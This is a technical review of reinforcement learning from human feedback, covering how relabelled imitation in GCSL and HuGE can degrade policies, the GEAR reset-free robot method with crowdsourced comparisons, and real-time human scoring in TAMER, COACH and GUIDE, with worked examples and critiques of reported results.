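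Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the improvement step never makes the policy worse than the average. But the average itself can be much worse than the policy the agent started with. They prove three negative results by counterexample:

- Relabelled imitation can miss the best policy.
- One round can leave the agent worse at a goal than it was before.
- Repeated rounds can make it worse every time.

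The simplest example has one state, two equally common goals and an action that is a single number. Each goal starts with its own policy. Averaging mixes the two policies, and reweighting the mixture by each goal's reward only partly separates them. The resulting policies earn about 13% less reward than the originals. A larger network or more data would not help, because the mixture itself causes the drop in reward.

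Averaging hurts when the agent passes through the same state on the way to goals that need different actions there. If the goals need similar actions, pooling the data makes the estimates more reliable. If the agent visits different states on the way to different goals, averaging has no effect.

In HuGE, people's answers affect which breadcrumb states the goal selector chooses. They therefore affect p(g | s), the weights in the averaging step of Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, though that work did not study human feedback.

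### Two actions and two goals

This invented example is close to one in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022). An agent makes a single move. Action L takes it to goal A 60% of the time and to goal B 40% of the time. Action R has the opposite odds. The best policy always takes L for A and R for B, and succeeds 60% of the time for either goal.

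Suppose the agent starts with these best policies and practises both goals equally often. In 100 attempts, it takes L 50 times and R 50 times. L leads to A 30 times and R leads to A 20 times. After relabelling, the agent has 50 examples of reaching A, and 60% of them use L. It learns to take L for A only 60% of the time, so its success rate falls to

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Averaging lowered the success rate from 0.60 to 0.50, and improvement then raised it to 0.52. The examples are all accurate, since R did lead to A 20 times, but imitating them means treating a lucky outcome as a sign of a good choice.

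Štrupl and colleagues found the same drop in their version, and further rounds did not reverse it. More generally, they prove that this kind of imitation cannot converge to the best policies for goals one step away if two of those goals need different actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

### How people's mistakes reach the policy

Now suppose that A is the real target, but mistaken answers lead the goal selector to choose B nine times out of ten. In 100 attempts, the agent takes R 90 times and L 10 times. R leads to A 36 times and L leads to A 6 times, so only one in seven examples of reaching A uses L. The success rate at A becomes

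1/7 × 0.6 + 6/7 × 0.4 = 0.43.

Human error has made the policy worse at the target even though the loss uses no human labels. The success rate at B is still 0.59 because most of the data come from an action that suits B.

More training does not necessarily help. If the agent trains only on fresh data and keeps heading for B nine times out of ten, L becomes rarer in every round. Success at A falls towards 0.40, the worst rate possible in this example. HuGE's random actions would keep some L in the data, but they would not remove the imbalance.

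Eysenbach and colleagues ran a similar test on a small navigation task with two goals, where the agent practised one goal nine times as often as the other. With imitation, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one.

The size of the loss depends on how reliable the actions are. This table extends the invented example. Reliability is how often L leads to A and R leads to B, and each result is the success rate at A after one round of imitation, starting from the best policies.

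| Reliability of actions | Best possible | Both actions equally common | R nine times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When outcomes are certain, there is no loss, because every example of reaching A uses L. How rare those examples are then doesn't matter, as long as some exist and the policy fits them.

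This last row also shows an advantage of HuGE over maximising a reward model. If a reward model also wrongly scored B above A, an agent maximising it would always take R and never reach A, whereas an agent that imitates relabelled data would reach A whenever someone asked for it.

The example is close to a worst case because every attempt passes through the same state. HuGE still learned to reach the target from very noisy answers in the four rooms, but that test was unlikely to expose the problem. Most breadcrumbs further along the route there require the same move through the same doorway, so averaging does little harm. A junction where different breadcrumbs require different turns would be a harder test, especially for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

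### When the claim holds

The claim that the policy converges to the optimum is reasonable under four conditions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result, or the goals that the agent practises in that state all call for the same action.
- The data include a successful route to the target.
- The policy knows how many steps it has left.
- The policy reproduces the patterns in its data almost perfectly.

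HuGE's policy does not meet the third condition, which can harm it even when every action has a certain outcome. Suppose a robot stands next to its target. A step forward reaches the target, while a step back leads to a place from which the robot always returns. If misguided exploration often sent the robot back before it reached the target, both actions lead to the target in the relabelled data. If 90% of these examples start with a step back, the policy learns to step back 90% of the time. Stepping back and returning takes two time steps, so the robot gets only five chances to step forward in ten time steps and reaches the target 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time.

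If the policy were given the number of steps left, then with one step left it would learn only from one-step examples, all of which go forward. Ghosh and colleagues also left this input out of their main experiments, and their agents still learned fairly direct routes. Adding it sped up learning in a lunar landing game but hurt exploration on a pushing task. Omitting the input therefore leaves a gap in the guarantee but does not always cause a fault in practice.

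HuGE deletes the steps in which the robot is stuck, which corrects one imbalance in the data but not an imbalance between two actions that both move the robot.

### What GCSL's own analysis guarantees

Ghosh and colleagues defend relabelled imitation with two theorems. The more general one applies even when outcomes are uncertain. It gives a lower bound on the policy's probability of success, J(π):

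J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

The imitation objective J_GCSL(π) is higher when the policy gives the recorded actions higher probabilities. T is the length of an episode, α is the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and C does not depend on the new policy. Training raises J_GCSL(π), which tends to raise the bound.

But the actual success rate can fall even when its lower bound rises. The penalty also grows quickly with episode length. With 50 steps, as in the four rooms, and α = 0.1, it is 4 × 50 × 49 × 0.01 = 98, while a success rate is always between 0 and 1.

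Ghosh and colleagues also analyse how much relabelling loosens the bound. The bound is tight if the agent rarely misses its goal, or if its failed trajectories resemble its successful ones. The two-action example meets neither condition. When training starts from the best policies, 40% of attempts miss, and the failed attempts that end at A all used R, whereas the successful ones all used L.

The other theorem gives a stronger guarantee but requires deterministic outcomes and a data-collecting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the learned policy differs from the ideal imitator by at most ε in every state, its success rate is less than εT below the best possible, where T is the number of steps in an episode. The shortfall can therefore be large in long episodes. With a 1% difference in every state, it could reach up to 50 percentage points over 50 steps.

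*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that in deterministic environments, a single round of imitation finds an optimal policy for the situations that the data cover, provided the starting policy gives every action some chance. It also proves that the policy stays close to optimal when the environment is almost deterministic. But in some less predictable environments, a tiny change in the probabilities of outcomes can change performance abruptly.

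These proofs assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and a perfect fit. A robot that learns from camera images meets none of these conditions, and misguided exploration makes the shortage of data worse. If the agent spends nearly all its time in the wrong half of a building, its network may fit the few examples from the right half badly, even if every door works perfectly.

### Repairing the policy

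A simple change is to take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random from the policy. GCSL does this when it collects data, after the first 10,000 random steps. In the two-action example with balanced data, taking the most probable action restores the best policy for A, because L has a probability of 60%. But when R is nine times as common, R is also the most probable action for A, and always taking the most probable action lowers the success rate from 0.43 to 0.40. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that GCSL did better on its original benchmark tasks when it drew actions at random.

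If the user cares about only one goal, the agent can practise that goal alone. This removes the averaging step, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that the procedure then finds the best policy, provided every update is exact. HuGE needs breadcrumb states to find the target, so it could switch to practising only the real goal once it had found a route. In the skewed example, ten rounds of fresh data aimed only at A would raise the share of L from one in seven to about 91%.

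For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose *normalisation*. The agent trains a second policy, π_N(a | s), that imitates all the recorded actions without seeing any goal. It then computes its new policy as

π̃(a | s, g) ∝ [π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)] β(a | s, g).

Dividing by π_N corrects for how often the agent took each action. In the skewed example, the ratio is (1/7) / 0.1 = 1.43 for L and (6/7) / 0.9 = 0.95 for R. L therefore scores 1.5 times as high as R, which matches its true advantage of 60% to 40%. An agent that started with the best policy for A would keep it.

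On GCSL's original benchmark tasks, normalisation gave a median improvement of only 3%. The improvement rose to 149% when the data came from a policy that avoided its preferred action 95% of the time, and to 62% when the range of goals was narrower. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the original tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. A misled goal selector would send the agent towards a wrong goal, which neither modified test did, so the navigation task is closer to HuGE's situation.

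Normalisation also has a proof of near-optimality, but the proof holds only if the agent discards trajectories whose probabilities differ greatly between its policies for the intended and relabelled goals. The main experiments did not use this filter. Reweighting also cannot recover an action that the agent never tried.

Another option is to learn the value of each action instead of imitating actions in proportion to how often they appear. If the agent counts failures as well as successes, it will estimate that L reaches A 60% of the time and R 40%, however often it took each one. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning, a standard way of learning such values, outperformed imitation on relabelled data. Adding imitation to Q-learning helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the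 agent closer to the goal according to the learned values. Without that restriction, it made Q-learning worse.

The agent would then choose actions by a fitted score again, but the score would be fitted to its own experience rather than to people's answers. But learned values can be unstable. Ghosh and colleagues found that GCSL matched or beat a value-learning method on most of their tasks and was less sensitive to its settings. Replacing imitation with value learning could therefore remove one source of error but make training harder.

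*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* proposes training on failed attempts as well as successful ones, which can correct some of the bias that imitation would otherwise reinforce. If the agent heads for A, takes action R and ends at B, an added loss makes it less likely to take R when heading for A. The method judges whether an attempt failed by training a network to estimate whether two states are close, based on how near they appear to each other in the agent's own trajectories. This requires no human labels or hand-written distance measure, but if the network wrongly judges the final state to be close to the goal, the agent will count a failure as a success.

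## GEAR: learning without resets from crowdsourced comparisons

When a real robot trains with HuGE, a person or a purpose-built mechanism has to reset the scene after each attempt. Balsells and colleagues designed GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning) to avoid these resets. The robot starts each attempt where the last one ended, while people on the internet compare pairs of states it has visited.

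### Why HuGE needs resets

Resets let an agent try different actions from the same state and compare the results. They also free it when it gets stuck. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) point out that some states are much easier to enter than to leave, just as falling down is easier than getting back up.

HuGE also depends on resets because they make every trip begin at the start, so the policy usually has at least one example of getting from there to any breadcrumb state. Without resets, it may have no example that begins at the robot's current state.

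Balsells and colleagues report that HuGE often chose infeasible states in their reset-free simulations, and that the agent got trapped. Suppose a robot arm once pushed a bowl from the middle of a table almost to the target, and the goal selector rates that final position highly. In the latest attempt, the bowl slid into a corner. HuGE will still often choose the position near the target, although the policy has never moved a bowl out of a corner and may press it in further.

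### There and back with one policy

Many reset-free methods train one policy to do the task and another to undo it. Both policies need a reward that works from any position the robot might get into. GEAR instead uses a single goal-conditioned policy that moves the robot toward the target until it arrives, then back toward the start, and repeats.

On the way, the agent heads for breadcrumb states, which Balsells and colleagues call sub-goals. The system chooses each one as follows:

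1. It draws a batch of visited states as candidates.
2. A density model estimates how common it is in the training data to get from the robot's current state to each candidate. The system discards candidates that score below a threshold.
3. It draws one of the remaining candidates with HuGE's sampling rule, which favours states that people's comparisons place closer to the current destination.
4. If no candidates remain, the agent acts at random.

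GEAR chooses a breadcrumb state every five steps, whereas HuGE keeps one for a whole episode. The policy still learns by hindsight relabelling and imitation.

The density model trains on the same relabelled pairs of earlier and later states as the policy. The policy learns only from these pairs, so it should have learned the route where they are plentiful. The system therefore keeps a candidate g when p(s, g) ≥ ε, where s is the current state, p the estimated density and ε the threshold. The model can be a table of counts in small environments and is a neural network in larger ones.

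Because the robot travels both ways, it passes through the same doorways in opposite directions. If its actions are unreliable, averaging across goals in this kind of data can make an imitating policy worse.

### One choice among four candidates

In this invented example, the robot is in the bottom left of the four rooms, heading for the target in the top right. The density model is a table of counts with a threshold of 5. The robot has been near the target before, but almost always on trips that began in the top left room.

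| Candidate | Estimated distance to target | Examples of getting there from here | Chance with the filter | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the target room | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 49% |
| Middle of the top left room | 1 | 8 | 57% | 29% |
| Doorway to the top left room | 1.5 | 20 | 35% | 18% |
| Bottom right room | 3 | 40 | 8% | 4% |

Without the filter, the system would choose the edge of the target room about half the time, although the policy has only one example of the robot getting there from its current position. With the filter, it usually chooses the top left room, where the robot has many examples of the next stage.

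The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 1, all four candidates would pass, and at 50 none would, so the robot would act at random. Balsells and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 5, 10 and 20 in the four rooms and found that 5 worked best. They call choosing the right threshold critical.

The count also depends on how often the robot has been in its current position. Suppose it has been in a certain corner only three times and went to the doorway each time. The doorway seems reachable from there, but a count of 3 is below the threshold, so the robot acts at random. This may be sensible, since a network can't learn much from three examples, but it means the filter measures familiarity as well as reachability.

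### Four simulated tasks

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on four simulated tasks. An agent moved between the two rooms farthest apart in a four-room layout, and a wheeled robot crossed a furnished kitchen and living room. One robot arm pushed a puck to a given position, and another opened and closed a microwave. The agents trained without resets, but each test began from the normal starting position.

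A synthetic teacher answered all the questions in this comparison. For the navigation tasks, it measured distances around walls and furniture, which again required knowledge of the floor plan. For the microwave task, it judged only the hand's distance from the handle until the robot had nearly reached the goal state.

GEAR learned all four tasks. The other methods failed on most of them, and Balsells and colleagues note that some never succeeded. They published the success rates only as curves, each averaged over four runs.

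The comparison with HuGE is the most informative because both methods learn their policies in the same way. In the pushing task, GEAR's agent reached a much higher share of its breadcrumb states, even though HuGE's agent had more time to reach each one. This shows the filter removes states the robot cannot reach, but a filter that allowed only very short trips would also give a high share. GEAR's higher success rate on the tasks is better evidence that its choices were useful.

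GEAR also chooses breadcrumb states more often than HuGE, whose episodes in the pushing task can last 75 steps. The more frequent choices may account for some of GEAR's lead. In a separate test, GEAR performed about equally well when it chose every 5 or 10 steps, but worse when it chose every step or every 20 steps. Testing HuGE with a new choice every five steps would have shown how much of the lead comes from choosing more often.

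The remaining comparisons provide less evidence about human feedback. GEAR beat a reward-model agent, but it also beat an agent that alternated between the target and the start with a dense, hand-written reward. Balsells and colleagues attribute that agent's poor results partly to PPO, which needs more experience than relabelled imitation. The learned reward alone therefore can't explain the reward-model agent's failure. GEAR also beat VICE, which learns to recognise success from examples, and a version of GCSL that always aimed directly for the target or the start.

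### Crowds, experts and single annotators

In the four rooms, Balsells and colleagues also trained GEAR with answers from four groups of people:

| Annotators | Number of people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks | 66 | 445 |
| People from a university mailing list, mostly in computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance with no knowledge of robotics or the project | 1 | 327 |
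| An expert very familiar with the project and its algorithms | 1 | 341 |

GEAR learned the task with every group, which shows that expertise isn't necessary for it. Balsells and colleagues conclude that non-expert feedback does not reduce performance. But the number of answers differed between groups by more than a factor of two, so the experiment can't show how useful an expert's answer is compared with a novice's.

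The crowd was also more select than "non-expert" suggests. Workers needed Mechanical Turk's Masters qualification, which requires a good record on earlier tasks. Each worker was given 12 questions, four of them about a control task with known answers. The researchers kept a worker's answers only if the worker completed all 12 questions and, on the control questions, made at most one mistake and gave at most one "I don't know". They discarded the answers of 12 of the 78 participants, or 15%.

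This check can identify people who misunderstood the instructions or clicked at random. It is less useful for catching a mistake that careful people share, such as judging by straight-line distance, unless the control questions happen to reveal it.

Each of the 66 accepted workers earned $0.50 for a set of comparisons that took about two minutes, for a total of about $33. An optional survey asked about sex and age but not about experience with robots. Balsells and colleagues call the workers non-experts based on where they recruited them, without testing what they knew.

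### Training two real robots

Mechanical Turk workers also guided two real robots. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to drive between opposite corners of a room with obstacles. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of an enclosed area.

| | Navigation | Bowl pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 453 | 200 |
| Annotators | 40 | 22 |
| Training time | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Demonstrations | About 10 | 10 |

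Both robots improved during training, and Balsells and colleagues report that the robots learned their tasks. The real robots were trained only with GEAR, so these runs show that the system works but not how much the answers or the filter contributed.

The feedback was asynchronous, but not very sporadic. The navigation robot received about 60 answers an hour on average, and the arm about 200. The robots in the HuGE experiments received at most 25 an hour.

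The robots still needed some help during training. The bowl sometimes got stuck in a corner, and someone had to nudge it about once every 30 minutes. That is far less work than resetting the bowl after every attempt, but someone still has to be nearby. The TurtleBot also had a hand-built collision-avoidance system that used a depth camera above the room. Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration can be unsafe, and neither the density model nor people's comparisons measure whether a movement is dangerous.

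The ten demonstrations probably helped the density filter as well as the policy. A new robot has almost no examples, so few candidates can pass the threshold, and demonstrations supply the first routes. In simulation, starting with data from random exploration had a similar benefit, and more data helped more. But demonstrations that run only from the start to the target contain no examples of the way back, because each relabelled example leads from an earlier state to a later one.

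The robots also needed help perceiving their surroundings. The TurtleBot carried a red and a blue half-sphere so that the overhead camera could detect its position and direction, and a colour filter tracked the bowl. Balsells and colleagues say that such tracking needs considerable tuning. HuGE's real robot had learned directly from camera images, so GEAR was somewhat less general, although it could train without resets.

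Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the 200 answers for the bowl task contained at most 200 bits, equivalent to 25 characters of plain text. If the goal selector already assigns an answer a 90% probability, asking the question yields only about half a bit on average. Balsells and colleagues suggest that choosing better moments to ask could reduce the number of questions.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses that problem by having trainers judge individual actions as right or wrong instead of making comparisons. The balance of their judgements changes the agent's policy, so crowd mistakes can affect the policy more directly than in GEAR.

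### Density as a stand-in for reachability

Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that density is a valid measure of reachability only in a small set of *quasistatic* systems, in which momentum hardly matters and objects stay put when the robot stops. With a swinging load, for example, a robot that has often moved between two positions may still be unable to do so at its current speed.

Density also doesn't record failures directly. Suppose the robot often reached the doorway from one spot in the past but has missed it on the last 20 attempts. The relabelled data show where those attempts ended, but the earlier successes remain, so in a table of counts the doorway still looks as reachable as before.

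*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does train on failures. A high-level policy proposes intermediate goals for a low-level policy to reach. People compare the proposals, and a separate network learns the number of steps between states, much as in dynamical distance learning. When the agent misses an intermediate goal, training pushes the estimated distance to that goal towards the maximum. The system penalises proposals beyond a certain distance and relaxes this limit as the low-level policy improves.

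Zhou and colleagues give a good reason for combining human guidance with such a limit. People tend to prefer intermediate goals close to the final one, even when the agent can't reach them yet. In one test, the agent needed an average of 3,522 episodes to succeed reliably when it received no feedback, and 1,820 when it received ten synthetic labels every 100 episodes (about 180 in total).

MENTOR does not replace GEAR, though. It trains in ordinary episodes, and its high-level policy maximises a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Most of its experiments used synthetic labels. Human labels disagreed with the synthetic ones 10–20% of the time. The agent learned at a similar speed from human labels, but only in a single run on each of two tasks.

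Patil and colleagues estimate reachability by training a network to predict γ^t, where t is the number of steps the current policy needs to reach its goal. If γ is 0.99, a goal 10 steps away scores about 0.90 and one 100 steps away scores about 0.37. They use the score to decide when the agent should turn round, so that it doesn't waste time practising where it is already competent. GEAR could use a similar score to filter candidates, but it would need a test for whether the robot had reached any given breadcrumb state. Patil and colleagues need such a test only for the task's goals and starting positions.

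### When nothing useful is within reach

A better reachability estimate still cannot help if the robot has knocked an object off the table. GEAR might correctly discard every candidate, but it would then act at random, which won't bring the object back.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, measured how serious this problem can be. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune large policies, which others had pretrained on demonstrations, to control simulated arms in pick-and-place tasks. One policy reached a success rate of 65% with a reset after every task, but only 2% with a reset after every 32 tasks. When resets were rare, objects gradually spread across the table and out of the arm's reach, leaving few successful attempts to learn from.

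Returning only the arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised success from 2% to about 12%. Training the policy to put the objects back itself did no better than occasional scheduled resets. Resetting the scene whenever an object had left the arm's reach helped most, raising success from 14% to 64% in a later comparison. It was still the best strategy when every method was allowed the same 1,000 resets. The study did not use human comparisons, but its results suggest that GEAR should call for help when an object is out of reach instead of continuing at random.

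Wrong answers can also have longer-lasting effects without resets. If a bad comparison leads the robot to push a bowl into a corner, a reset puts the bowl back before the next episode in HuGE, but in GEAR the next attempt starts with the bowl still in the corner. The human label still does not enter the policy's loss, but the mistake can limit what the robot can practise until someone moves the bowl.

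Calling a person for help also takes time. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measured the time spent on practice with a low-cost arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. Under a simple rule, the arm attempted whichever task was possible and called a person if the cube was out of reach. Over three sessions, 79% of attempts succeeded, but failures took up 27% of the arm's working time. Also calling for help after two failures in a row did not save any robot time. The policies were not learning during this test, so it measured the time practice took but not its benefits.

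*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter much like GEAR's to choose whole tasks. A vision-language model looks at the table and rules out tasks that are impossible in the current scene. The system then favours the remaining tasks that the robot has recently done badly. If the robot fails at one task 10% of the time and another 60% of the time, it practises the second six times as often when both are possible.

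On a real robot arm with eight tasks, this raised the average success rate from 55% to 71.9%. The vision-language model, rather than a person, labelled the outcomes during training, using pictures taken before and after each attempt. In a separate test, its labels matched human judgements on all 100 pairs of pictures. But the robot learns by maximising a reward based on these labels, so a consistent error in them could still teach it the wrong behaviour. The method also started with 400 demonstrations, whereas GEAR used about ten per robot.

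Even this system needed a person to intervene 30 times in a six-hour run. The robot had dropped something in an awkward position in 21 cases, objects were hard to separate in seven, and an object was out of reach in only two. Fang and colleagues also chose tasks that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that each attempt would leave something to practise. GEAR has a similar restriction because its robot must be able to return to the start, so it could practise opening a microwave but not cracking an egg.

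## GUIDE: real-time scoring by fifty untrained people

In GUIDE, a person watches the agent live and scores its behaviour continuously, whereas GEAR's annotators compared stored pictures. The agent treats each score as part of its reward. Unlike HuGE's comparisons, live scores can teach an agent how to behave as well as where to end up. But the person has to pay attention throughout, and their mistakes become part of what the agent maximises.

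### TAMER and Deep TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, an early method of this kind. The trainer presses one key to approve of what the agent has just done and another to disapprove. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's reaction to action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that trainers already consider an action's consequences when they judge it.

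TAMER does not learn from moments when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped. The agent keeps acting on its current predictions.

In a fast task, the agent takes several more actions before the trainer can react. TAMER therefore spreads each key press over recent actions, according to how likely each is to be the one the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and each key press counted towards actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

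Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. No earlier method had learned so quickly, although some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

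Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that could learn from game images. For each piece of feedback h and each recent action, training minimises

w [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that action. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes, typically giving around 1,000 pieces of feedback. They had first played two games themselves and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Six of the nine ended up with an agent that played better than they did.

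The trainers tended to give feedback only once the pins fell, two to four seconds after the important action. Spreading the feedback evenly over the previous four seconds or so therefore worked better than concentrating it on the last second. The right correction for delay depends on both how fast people react and what they are waiting to see.

### COACH: praise for improvement

TAMER works best if a trainer always reacts to the same action in the same way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people do this. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area, but the dog's behaviour was scripted. Each dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two episodes, and every dog took the same safe but indirect route in the third. The workers scored each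 step from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden area | 9.8 |
| Acceptable: took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

On average, people rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, therefore interprets a score as an estimate of the *advantage*:

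A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the forbidden route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that nearly always takes the forbidden route. Once the dog has learned the best route, the detour's advantage falls to about 6 − 10 = −4.

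COACH uses the score directly to make the action more or less likely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies TAMER as replacing the reward and COACH as acting on the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. COACH provably converges to a local optimum if the scores match the advantage, but the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a trainer can only estimate by watching the agent.

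The two methods can respond to praise in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a TurtleBot to stay still near a ball by giving TAMER many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because one reward was less than TAMER had predicted. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. COACH also learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

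### How GUIDE uses a score

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the keys with a scale on the screen. The trainer hovers the mouse over the scale, and the cursor's position gives each of the agent's decisions a score between −1 and 1. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) later reused these scores, ten of which cover about five seconds.

GUIDE corrects for delay by shifting every score back by a fixed time, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other two games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values in preliminary tests on themselves. The agent's reward at each step is then

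r = r_env + f,

where r_env is the game's own reward and f is the shifted score. A standard algorithm called DDPG trains the agent to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, so the agent plans ahead, unlike in TAMER.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as interactive reward shaping, but unlike the terms added in potential-based shaping, a trainer's scores need not cancel over an episode, so they can change which policy is optimal. In the Find Treasure game, for example, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. Suppose a trainer gives −1 to every step of a seven-step route to the treasure and 1 to every step of aimless wandering. Ignoring the discount, reaching the treasure earns 10 − 14 = −4 and wandering earns 0, so the agent should avoid the treasure.

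Few trainers would be so perverse, and the game's reward limits the damage from smaller mistakes. No score exceeds 1, so praise for wandering can at most cancel the time penalty. Outdated praise is the more realistic problem. DDPG reuses stored experience, so a high score from the first minute can still influence training after the trainer has started to expect more.

While the person gives scores, a second network learns to predict them from the agent's states and actions. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the scores instead. It is a reward model like the ones fitted to clip comparisons, except that it learns from numerical scores.

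### Fifty trainers and three games

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no prior training in the tasks or knowledge of the algorithms, and paid each of them $20 per session. They told the participants only to assess how well the agents performed. The three games were:

- *Bowling*: the agent chooses where to release the ball, when it starts to curve and in which direction.
- *Find Treasure*: the agent has up to 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze, and sees only the parts it has explored.
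- *Hide-and-Seek*: the agent chases an opponent through a maze. The opponent follows a fixed program and runs away when the agent comes near.

Two agents learned from the game's reward alone, one using DDPG and the other SAC. A third used a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues adapted to continuous actions. In the two maze games, they also trained DDPG with a dense, hand-written reward for exploring until the target came into view and for being close to it afterwards.

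All the methods performed similarly in Bowling, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. In the maze games, GUIDE did better than both DDPG and Deep TAMER. Zhang and colleagues report results for all 50 trainers and for the 15 who did best on a set of cognitive tests, but they mostly give best cases.

| GUIDE compared with | Trainers | Reported gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Apparently the top 15 | Up to 30% |
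| Deep TAMER | Apparently the top 15 | Up to 50% |
| DDPG | All 50 | "A large margin", with no figure |
| Deep TAMER | All 50 | Up to 40 percentage points |

The best-known figure, 30%, is therefore not the average gain from an untrained person's feedback. It is also unclear whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. In the GUIDE paper, it is a gain over the same algorithm without human feedback, but *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), an article from Duke Pratt School of Engineering, describes it as a gain over the best human-guided methods.

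GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Because both agents used the same algorithm, the comparison is good evidence that people's scores sped up learning in the maze games. But training lasted only 20 minutes, so the results don't show whether DDPG would have caught up with more training.

The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. That agent didn't receive the game's reward, looked only one step ahead and learned from good, neutral or bad labels instead of a continuous scale. Any of these differences could explain GUIDE's lead, so it can't be credited to the hovering interface alone.

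Each GUIDE participant trained their own agent, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how much trainers differed. In this respect the study is stronger than the HuGE crowd study, in which 109 volunteers jointly trained one agent. In the maze games, more people trained an agent to a given success rate with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER.

However, the study did not compare the untrained people with experts. It also kept the game's reward throughout, so it shows that untrained people can help an agent towards a goal a programmer has already defined, not that they can define the goal themselves.

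The feedback was far from sporadic either. At two scores a second, ten minutes of training produces about 1,200 scores, while the HuGE robot that moved socks received four to seven answers an hour. GUIDE's participants also had to watch live, and nobody tested what happens when they watch only some of the time.

### Better exploration from a changed reward

Zhang and colleagues suspected that people's scores helped partly by making the agent explore more efficiently. They tested this in Find Treasure by measuring how much of the maze the agent had revealed at each step of an episode. After two minutes of human feedback, GUIDE's agents revealed the maze faster than DDPG's, but DDPG's agents caught up as training continued.

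This fits the idea that people's scores help most early on, when the agent rarely finds the treasure and the game's reward gives it little direction. But the test included only the 15 trainers with the highest cognitive scores. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare GUIDE with an agent that received an automatic novelty bonus, which might have produced the same early exploration without a person.

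If the scores mainly helped the agent explore, they might not need to be part of its objective. They could instead guide where the agent explores, as in HuGE, while the game's reward alone trains the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell from the study whether adding human scores to the reward is worth the risk.

### Who makes a good trainer

Before training the agents, every participant took six short cognitive tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, reacted to a colour change and predicted where a moving ball would go. They also recognised rotated shapes, found pieces that fitted together and identified a maze from a video of someone moving through it.

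People who did better overall on the tests tended to train better agents, and the shape-rotation and piece-fitting tests were the strongest predictors. Zhang and colleagues give the overall correlation as 7.522, but a correlation can't exceed 1. With 50 people, the reported p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, not the 0.75 that a misplaced decimal point would suggest. A correlation of 0.45 would mean that test results account for roughly a fifth of the variation between trainers.

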